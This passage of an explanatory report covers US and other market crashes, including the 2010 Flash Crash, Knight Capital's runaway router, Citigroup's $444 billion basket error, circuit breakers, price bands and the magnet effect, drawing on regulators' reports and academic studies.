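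Differences between exchanges may have made the crash worse. The CFTC and SEC's preliminary report examined a New York Stock Exchange rule that slowed trading in a share after a sharp move so that more orders could arrive. Some argued that this only diverted sell orders to exchanges still running at full speed, while others thought it attracted buyers and reduced the fall. Shortly before 2:40, two other exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, which the rules allowed when an exchange repeatedly took longer than a second to respond. Arca was the main exchange for almost all ETFs, so this could have cut these funds off from buyers. In May 2010 the regulators still treated both effects as hypotheses.

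Extreme prices were rare that day. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. Of the roughly 7.1 million trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 20,000 (0.3%) were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level.

### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common rule for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. The SEC told Congress that they cancelled any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the last trade at or before 2:40. The number of affected securities was 286 in an early count and more than 300 in the final report. About 70% of the securities that fell far enough for cancellation were ETFs. Several options exchanges also cancelled some of their trades the next day.

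Under the rule, if a share had traded at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $15 (62.5% lower) got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 (57.5% lower) had to accept the loss. FOW pointed out that many trades at badly depressed prices therefore stood.

Uncertainty about cancellations may also have kept buyers away during the crash. A firm that bought a share at $15 and immediately sold it at $20 would expect to earn $5. If the exchange later cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a share it no longer had and might have to pay $40 to replace it. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold for cancellations only after the close, so traders could not tell at 2:50 which purchases would stand, and they later complained to the regulators about this. The SEC also found that stub quotes accounted for a significant proportion of the cancelled trades, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub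 quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*.

### What caused it

Early rumours blamed a "fat finger", a trader typing the wrong number. Within two weeks, regulators reported that they had found no evidence of this, or of hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule them out. In September they named the automated sale of 75,000 contracts as the trigger. In their account, the sale hit a market already short of buyers, and other programs' reactions turned it into a crash.

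The day after the final report came out, CME Group objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge, that other traders did not know its total size, and that prices were falling before it began. By CME's figures, the seller was a small part of the market and did more than half of its selling while prices rose. Waddell & Reed had defended itself similarly in May, saying that its trades on 6 May were part of the normal running of its funds and pointing out that more than 250 firms had traded the E-mini as prices fell.

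CME had its own contract and customers to defend, but its figures do not contradict the regulators'. They compare the sale with different totals:

| What the fund sold, as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| All E-mini volume that day | 1.3% |
| Volume while the program was running | just under 9% |
| All sales in the steepest three and a half minutes | under 5% |
| Net sales by investors reducing their holdings, 2:32 to 2:45 p.m. | about 44% |

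The 5% figure probably reflects a lag in the program's design. It based its orders on the previous minute's volume, so when volume jumped, its share of the total dropped until it caught up.

The last row of the table, derived from the regulators' numbers, is the most informative because it leaves out contracts that fast traders merely passed around. During those 13 minutes, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, including the fund's 35,000. Investors who wanted to add to theirs bought only about 50,000. Without the fund, sellers would have offered about 45,000, slightly fewer than buyers took. This is strong evidence that the fund's sale mattered far more than a share of 1.3% suggests. It is not proof, because some people bought only because the price had fallen, and some of the other sellers may also have been reacting to the fall. CME is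 right that the market was already under strain, since net selling was about 13 times its level in the same minutes of the previous three days.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders more closely, using exchange records from 3 to 6 May that identified the account behind every trade. They concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Fast traders were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved.

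For example, buyers might want 100 more contracts at 1,100 index points, with the next-best bid a quarter of a point lower. A fast trader's program detects a wave of selling and sells to those buyers first. A slower seller then gets the lower price, which costs him $12.50 a contract. Such moves go both ways on a quiet day and largely cancel out, but on 6 May they mostly pushed the price down, just when fast traders were also trying to sell contracts they already held.

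Kirilenko and his colleagues also suggest that losses to fast traders, such as those from sniping, may have made ordinary market makers less willing to absorb a large sale. They could not measure this effect because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results. Their work is not an independent check on the official account, because Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC and the regulators based part of their description of the trigger on an early version of the paper.

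Another suspect emerged almost five years later. In April 2015, at the request of the United States, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's complaint, his program had kept sell orders worth almost $200 million in the E-mini's book for more than two hours before the crash, and moved them whenever the price came close enough for someone to accept them. Other traders would have seen far more selling than there really was. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

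He admitted in his plea that he had deceived the market, but this did not establish that he had caused the crash. His fake orders may have discouraged buyers and left fewer buy orders in the book when the fund began to sell. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, around five minutes before the low, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash.

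## Knight Capital in August 2012

On 1 August 2012 a fault in Knight Capital's software cost the firm more than $460 million, and its staff had about 45 minutes to stop it. Knight was a broker and market maker in New Jersey that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fault was in one firm's software, whereas the Flash Crash involved programs at many firms reacting to one another. The main public account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

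### How old code came back to life

A router called SMARS was one of Knight's main systems for sending orders to the market. It took each incoming "parent" order and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other venues to fill it. The fault in SMARS developed over nine years.

- **2003:** Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- **2005:** Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was full. Knight moved this counter to another part of the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
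- **July 2012:** The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new program for small investors' orders. Knight wrote code for it that was meant to replace Power Peg. To switch the new code on, Knight reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
- **From 27 July 2012:** Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody did.

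When the program opened on 1 August, seven servers read the flag correctly and ran the new code. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter. If a customer wanted 100 shares, that server bought 100, had no record of the purchase, and kept buying. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customer's order was complete but did not pass this to the router.

The faulty code processed only 212 customer orders, but the router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

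Knight still held these positions after it stopped the router, and it lost the $460 million getting out of them. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) put the loss at $440 million and described the firm as on the brink of bankruptcy. Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013.

### What the staff saw

The first evidence of the fault came at 8:01 a.m., when some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to start sending e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. After the opening, nobody used them to find the fault.

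Once the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, which the positions passed within the first second if they grew at a steady rate. Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders, so passing it had no effect.

The monitoring screen was little help. It gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate that morning. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

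Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began to run Power Peg as well.

It was natural to suspect the new code on its first day in use, and the repair would have been reasonable if that code had been at fault. Other firms had made similar mistakes. Finextra's *Chicago Fed calls for tighter control of high speed traders* describes a firm where a programmer fixed the error behind one runaway algorithm but introduced a bug that caused another.

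### Signal, diagnosis, switch or rule

Knight's staff had no warning sign they would recognise until after the market opened, when positions were far beyond the account's limit. They did not know the cause, but they could have disconnected the router anyway.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. It also found that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, a switch to halt the router would have been little use, because staff would still have had to cut off customers' orders on a suspicion and answer for it if they were wrong.

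Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so spending ten minutes looking for the cause put $100 million at risk. Even if staff had thought there was only a one-in-ten chance of a runaway router, the expected cost of those ten minutes would have been $10 million. Unless halting would have cost more than that, it was probably better to halt first and investigate afterwards. Staff did not know these figures at the time, which is a reason for a firm to set a threshold for halting in advance.

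People still had time to make this decision, since forty-five minutes is ample time to disconnect a machine. But the speed of the trading made every minute they took extremely expensive.

### The Market Access Rule

US regulators had foreseen this kind of accident. In November 2010, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. This "naked" access could reduce latency, but it left the broker legally responsible for trades it might not know about.

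The SEC gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person watching a screen cannot reliably prevent that, so the SEC required automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange.

Before Knight's failure, the Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) required a broker's controls to be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls also had to reject orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker had to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive had to certify that they complied.

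Knight had controls at earlier stages, but too little protection at the point where orders left the router. It did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, a check that could have exposed the fault immediately. Its price limit did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the day's first auction, such as the 212. Knight also had no firm-wide limit that would automatically block further orders, although one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

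Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule came in and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In a smaller accident in October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders.

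Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The accident had already cost the firm $460 million. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent it, and the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have done so.

Speed competition explains little of this failure, although it gives firms a reason to skimp on checks. A second technician could have inspected the eight servers before the market opened without slowing any orders.

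### Kill switches and testing after Knight

Finextra reports that every exchange the Chicago Fed interviewed had experienced at least one runaway algorithm, as had two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money. The Chicago Fed recommended caps on the number of orders a firm can send in a given period, limits on positions and losses, and a kill switch to stop trading.

The Market Access Rule mentions neither kill switches nor software testing. The SEC nonetheless applied the rule's general wording to both in the Knight case, finding that the firm's controls over new code and its preparation for emergencies were inadequate. The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review them. The general wording lets each broker choose controls that suit its systems, but a broker may not learn that its controls are inadequate until something goes wrong.

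The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific. Several of its requirements correspond closely to what failed at Knight.

| What went wrong at Knight | What the European rules require |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | A person chosen by senior management reviews any material change before it goes live |
| Nobody retested old code after altering it | Firms test again after substantial changes, and keep such tests separate from live trading |
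| The router repeated orders without limit | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee restarts it |
| Staff ignored the error messages | Monitoring systems produce alerts within five seconds, and staff must respond in good time |
| Staff had no guidance on disconnecting | The firm can cancel all its unfilled orders immediately and has a policy for using this power |

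*Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that a firm may use several switches and procedures instead of one physical button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all of its orders at once. Cancelling unfilled orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have sent more. The regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down the algorithm itself.

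Exchanges provide another layer of protection. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have ways of managing sharp price moves across the market.

Despite detailed rules, national regulators diverged in how they supervised pre-trade controls, testing and other matters, so ESMA issued a briefing in February 2026 (ESMA, 2026). The briefing is not binding (CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*).

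### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The UK kept the European rules on algorithmic trading after it left the EU. An error at Citigroup's London trading arm on 2 May 2022 tested how well the bank had put such safeguards into practice. The details come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

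A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of about $444 billion. Because a price feed had failed, the system substituted a price of −1. The field the trader used to check the total therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

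A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The trader could override every warning except the 65 "hard" blocks without scrolling down, and did so. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it at order entry | $248 billion |
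| The execution system rejected it on arrival | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket. Most of the rest stayed off the market because the selling algorithm was designed to spread orders over the day. Citigroup still sold about 24 times what the trader had intended and lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close.

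The staff who should have caught the error missed it. The team that normally monitored such orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk, which received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and escalated none of them. While prices fell, that desk's staff called other trading desks and searched the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the trading ended, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

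At Citigroup, the trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07, about ten minutes after selling began. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. The monitoring staff had hundreds of alerts but did not recognise what they meant. Knight's managers had seen the unwanted positions when the market opened but had no rule for acting on them.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket to prevent this kind of error since 2013, but the bank had never introduced one in London. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

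The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. It also found that the bank had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

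Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had restored the 5% threshold, cut the limit for each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, and added a hard block in London for baskets worth more than $4 billion. The new block would have stopped the $444 billion basket before any of it reached the market. A mistaken order for $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup sold that morning, would still pass the block and would have to be caught by the limits on individual shares or by the trader.

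## Circuit breakers: what trading halts achieved

Kill switches and order limits apply to one firm, whereas a circuit breaker halts or limits trading for everybody when prices move too far too fast, so no firm falls behind a rival by stopping. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The Brady Report, produced by a presidential task force, observed that the disorder had acted as an unplanned circuit breaker once the market ran short of buyers. The task force wanted exchanges to agree on halts in advance instead of leaving them to "chaos and system failure".

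The exchanges have since raised and lowered the thresholds several times. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts these changes. The exchanges wrote it with advisers from trading firms, a bank and a fund manager.

| Rules of | Fall in a day that halts trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points in the Dow (then 12% or 19%) | One or two hours |
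| 1997 | 350 or 550 points in the Dow (then 5.4% or 8.5%) | 30 minutes or one hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% in the Dow | From 30 minutes to the rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

A circuit-breaker threshold set in points becomes a smaller percentage as share prices rise. On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the 350-point limit after falling only 4.54%, and a drop of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow had lost another 200 points and the exchanges closed for the day. SEC staff later found little evidence of the kind of buyer shortage that would have justified a halt. The exchanges switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%, but on 6 May 2010 the Dow fell only about 9%, so the breaker was not triggered. The lowest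 threshold is now 7%, a compromise between the experiences of 1997 and 2010.

S&P Dow Jones Indices now recalculates the S&P 500 every second, and a central computer compares it with the previous day's close. When the index is down 7%, the computer alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. Nobody has to approve a halt, because officials made that decision when they chose the thresholds. Regulators can also stop trading at their own discretion, and Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) covers both these powers and the automatic rules.

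### Price bands for single securities

A market-wide breaker does nothing for a single share that collapses while the index holds steady. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced pauses for individual securities, which they later replaced with the Limit Up-Limit Down Plan. The plan keeps the price of each security inside a moving band. Here is how it works for a large company's share, with invented prices:

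1. **Reference price.** Trades over the past five minutes averaged $100.
2. **Band.** The band for such a share is normally 5% either way, so nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105.
3. **Waiting state.** Sellers cut their lowest offer to $95, but no buyer will pay that much. A 15-second clock starts. If buyers take everything on offer at $95 in that time, or the sellers withdraw, trading carries on as normal.
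4. **Pause.** If the offers are still there after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange stops trading for five minutes and the other exchanges stop too.
5. **Reopening auction.** The main exchange collects orders during the pause and matches them at a single price, say $93. The new band runs from $88.35 to $97.65.

A price band prevents trades like the ones at one cent that exchanges had to cancel in 2010. The 15-second wait is long enough for a program to return with a new bid, and the five-minute wait gives a person a chance to find out whether there is news. Speed matters very little during the reopening auction, as in the batch auctions that Budish proposed.

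### Missing prices on 24 August 2015

*US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper by the fund manager BlackRock, described Monday 24 August 2015 as the first true test of these safeguards. Fears about the Chinese economy had pushed down prices around the world. Before New York opened, the E-mini future had fallen to its overnight limit, 5% below Friday's close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

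Trading was halted 1,278 times on August 24. More than 80% of the halts were in exchange-traded products, most of which are ETFs, according to an SEC official's remarks in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. An ETF is worth roughly as much as the shares it holds, but many of those shares had no price yet. BlackRock's spokeswoman said in InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* that 46% of equities had not opened after ten minutes. Among the larger companies of the S&P 500, about a quarter had not opened.

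Suppose a fund was worth $100 on Friday and 46% of its holdings have not opened. The rest are down 6%, which takes $3.24 off the fund. The fund is worth $95.84 if the missing shares open 2% down, but $89.86 if they open 15% down. A market maker who normally earns a cent or two per share now faces a range of about six dollars. He could usually use the futures price as a guide, but before the opening it could not fall below its 5% limit, however low traders thought it should go. Financial Advisor's *ETFs, Flash Crashes and the Blame Game* quotes an executive at the fund company State Street, who said that this uncertainty made market makers hesitate to enter the market.

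With few buyers left, the prices of some funds fell below their bands and the exchanges paused them. Each pause left traders with one fewer current price. Options on a paused fund had to stop trading too, and dealers who used the fund to hedge other positions lost that hedge. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) blamed the number of halts for prolonging the turmoil. WisdomTree sells such funds, so it had reason to blame the halts instead of the product.

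Comparing three funds gives this view some support. All three track the S&P 500, so missing share prices affected them equally. According to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), two of them followed the price of the S&P 500 future fairly closely, with spreads about six times their usual width. The third, a BlackRock iShares fund, strayed far from that price and was paused twice. Between the pauses, its spread widened to more than 250 times the average. Missing share prices alone therefore cannot explain this fund's problems. The first pause may have led its market makers to withdraw, but they may have already left for another reason.

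The same analysis covered 462 funds, of which 90 paused at least once and one paused 11 times. Only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds paused, compared with 23% of the least traded. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity. So the halts initially resulted from a shortage of buyers, even if they later made it worse.

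Late openings on the New York Stock Exchange were not the whole cause either. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100, whose companies list their shares on Nasdaq, was also extremely volatile.

One fault was how exchanges set the day's first reference price. If a security opened without a trade, they used the midpoint between the bid and the ask. Suppose a fund worth $96 opened with a bid of $70 and an ask of $98. The midpoint would be $84. Even with the band doubled to 10% for the first 15 minutes, its upper limit would be $92.40, below the fund's fair price. A bad opening quote alone might therefore have paused trading in the fund as its price rose towards $96.

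### What exchanges changed afterwards

Exchanges switched to using the previous day's close as the reference price for securities that open without a trade. Compliance Week (2016) reported that inconsistent responses by the exchanges had made the day worse. Reopening auctions still differed between exchanges in March 2020. Two extended the auction if its price would have fallen outside set limits, while Nasdaq did not. Funds whose auctions lacked this extension were more likely to pause again soon after reopening. Nasdaq has since added it.

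S&P Dow Jones Indices also changed its calculation of the S&P 500 to use prices from all exchanges, which makes stale prices less likely. The index counts a share at its old price until the share opens. If shares worth a quarter of the index have not opened and the rest are down 8%, the index shows a fall of 6%, too little to trigger the market-wide halt.

BlackRock went further and suggested halting the whole market whenever trading in enough individual securities had halted. BlackRock's vice chairman, Barbara Novick, argued that a common halt would be better than piecemeal ones (InvestmentNews, *BlackRock proposes shutting stock market down when volatility spikes*). Regulators have not had a good chance to judge the idea, because hardly any S&P 500 shares had paused before the market-wide halts of March 2020.

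### Four halts in March 2020

Between 1988 and the start of 2020, the market-wide breaker stopped trading on only one day, in October 1997. It then stopped trading four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The falls below are measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | S&P 500 down 7% at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
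| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt procedures worked on all four days. Each day, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached 7%, and kept it open until every security had resumed trading. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff listened to the call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. The human delay did little harm here because each halt lasted 15 minutes.

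The fifteen-minute halts also gave trading firms time to work through the questions that had kept them out of the market in 2010. Firms handled the halts better with practice. Differences between exchanges' procedures confused some firms during the first halt, but shares reopened fastest after the fourth.

Whether the halts calmed the market is less certain. The MWCB Working Group thinks they did, because price swings subsided after each reopening to roughly the level of other days that spring. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the Working Group notes that the first 15 minutes of a trading day are often the most volatile. On those days, swings might have subsided by ten o'clock even without a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also judged circuit breakers effective, but both verdicts come from organisations that run the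 halts.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, comparing the change around each halt with the change in a comparison group. It finds that the halts raised volatility and widened spreads immediately after reopening, but increased trading and, in particular, brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most. The result is mixed, though bringing buyers back is much of what a halt is meant to achieve.

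The finance professor Hui Chen doubts that the halts were needed. In an MIT Sloan article, he says he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the index's fall approached 7%. Lower prices were a reasonable response to the pandemic.

After the March halts, CME widened its overnight limit from 5% to 7%, to match the threshold for shares. It also arranged for index futures to resume trading five minutes before shares do, so that investors have a reference price when shares reopen. Both changes address the shortage of prices that caused trouble in 2015.

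### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer had cut the CSI 300 index of large companies by 45%. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and trading halted for 15 minutes. By 1:33 p.m. the index was down 7% and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January it fell 5% by 9:42 a.m. and 7% by 9:58, about a minute after reopening. The exchanges suspended the breaker from the next day. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman for the Chinese regulator, who said the breaker was "not the main reason" for the slump but had done more harm than good. *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland,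 reports the regulator's view that the breaker had amplified the swings.

Investors had another reason to sell that week. After the summer crash, the government had banned anyone who owned more than 5% of a company from selling, and the ban was due to expire on 8 January. Some analysts expected sales of more than a trillion yuan, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2016). This could explain why the market fell the first 5%, but it explains less well why it fell the last 2% within a minute of reopening.

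The Chinese design had the same weakness as the American rules of 1997. Its thresholds were low and close together, and reaching the upper one closed the market for the day. Anyone who hadn't sold by then had to hold the shares overnight.

### The magnet effect

Many traders suspect that a halt draws prices towards the threshold that triggers it, because people hurry to sell before they lose the chance. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known theoretical account is a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, which has two trading periods and traders who need to sell for reasons of their own, such as raising cash.

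As an invented example, suppose a fund has to sell 100,000 shares today. Selling them all at once would push the price down and cost the fund $10,000, while selling half now and half later would cost $2,500 per sale. If the market closed before the second sale, holding the unsold half would cost the fund $20,000.

| Chance that the market closes first | Expected cost of splitting the sale | Cost of selling everything now | Cheaper choice |
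|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | $10,000 | Split |
| 10% | $6,750 | $10,000 | Split |
| 40% | $12,000 | $10,000 | Sell now |

The fund would split the sale if there were no circuit breaker. But as the index nears the threshold, selling everything at once becomes cheaper, and that sale pushes the index still closer. Other sellers then see a higher chance of a trading halt and make the same calculation. This can happen even if no seller panics or misjudges what the shares are worth.

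In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen and three co-authors describe another way the same result can arise. Their model compares a market with a breaker to an otherwise identical market without one. Investors cannot adjust their holdings in response to news during a halt, so they want to own fewer shares before one begins. The price has to fall far enough to persuade somebody else to hold the shares they no longer want. In the model, as the price nears the threshold, volatility rises, large falls become more likely than large gains, and the probability of a halt grows faster and faster.

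Chen and his colleagues checked this against E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. According to MIT Sloan's summary, volatility, trading volume and the tendency towards sharp falls all increased as the index approached a threshold. But an index only gets near a 7% threshold by falling a long way, and markets become more volatile in a steep fall whether or not they have a breaker.

China's experience allows a better comparison, because the breaker existed for only four days. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, compared second-by-second futures prices from those days with prices from an earlier period without a breaker, when the index fell far enough to have triggered a halt. Near the threshold, the general downward trend and ordinary volatility did not change. But sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly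 more likely, and no such link appeared in the earlier period. Orders that demanded immediate trades also increased near the threshold, while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same. This fits the theory well, since hurried traders would produce that imbalance.

Four days is a small sample. Jian and colleagues also assume that no major news set those days apart from the weeks before, although the selling ban was nearing its end. Earlier research is divided, and most of it concerns limits on single shares. A study of trading in New York in October 1997 found behaviour consistent with a magnet effect.

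The MWCB Working Group found no evidence in March 2020 of a magnet effect, in which prices are pulled toward a halt threshold. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March and recovered before reaching the 7% threshold, and that its fall on 16 March stopped at 12.18%, short of the 13% threshold. These two days show that any such pull can be resisted, but they don't rule it out. On 16 March, the index also passed 7% one second after the opening, too soon for anyone to have watched it approach.

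The evidence for a magnet effect is therefore strongest where a halt is likely and being caught in one is costly. Chinese shares move more from day to day than American ones, yet China chose a lower threshold. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% or more within a day only 16 times since 1962, and such a fall now halts trading for 15 minutes. Chen recommends higher thresholds for markets that normally move more. A 20% fall would close the US market for the day, as a 7% fall did in China, but the S&P 500 has never come near that under the present rules, so the threshold's magnet effect, if any, is unknown.

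### Crashes without a common halt

On 15 October 2014, prices in the market for US government bonds, the largest such market in the world, rose sharply and fell back within 12 minutes. Starting at 9:33 a.m., buyers drove the yield on ten-year bonds down by 0.16 percentage points, and then sellers drove it back up. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015), a joint staff report by five US agencies, found no clear cause. Fast trading firms accounted for more than half of all trading. During those minutes they kept their spreads narrow but offered much smaller quantities, while banks widened their spreads and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale.

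Bond futures had circuit breakers, but the platforms for trading the bonds had none. Trading continued throughout, and prices still returned to roughly where they had started. This adds to the doubt about whether the five-second pause in May 2010 caused the rebound that followed.

Sterling's crash of 7 October 2016 involved a halt that covered only part of the market. The pound trades around the clock on many platforms, and this happened just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. The BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), from the central banks' international organisation, gives the sequence:

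| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Heavy selling takes the pound from $1.2600 to $1.2494 |
| 00:07:15 | CME pauses sterling futures for ten seconds; spreads widen sharply elsewhere |
| 00:07:29 | The future reaches its lower price limit |
| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches $1.20, and several platforms run out of buy orders |
| 00:07:41 | The pound trades at $1.1491, almost 9% down |
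| 00:09:29 | CME halts futures for two minutes |
| About 00:20 | Prices settle about 2.2% below where they began |

Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, put the fall at nearly 10% within about 40 seconds.

CME handles only about 5% to 10% of sterling trading in normal times. When it paused for ten seconds, sellers could still trade elsewhere, but dealers who based their quotes on CME prices no longer had them, and some withdrew. The BIS working group thinks the pause probably deepened the fall, although it could not separate the pause's effect from that of the price drop just before it. The staff on duty in Asia also had less experience of trading the pound and less authority to take risks, and the pause gave them little chance to reach a more experienced colleague.

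No large financial institution suffered serious losses. But some contracts depended on the market's lowest price, and there was no official figure for it, which made dealing with the aftermath awkward. Dealers told the central banks they were afraid to agree on one among themselves in case they broke competition rules.

### What a halt depends on

A halt limits how far prices can fall before people can look at them. It does not change how trading works after it resumes, when whoever reacts first again has the advantage. Halts also miss the fastest accidents. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders pushed the largest S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. That 3.7% rise would fit within a 5% band, and it ended long before a 15-second clock could have run out.

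Even for slower events, halts have worked well only under certain conditions.

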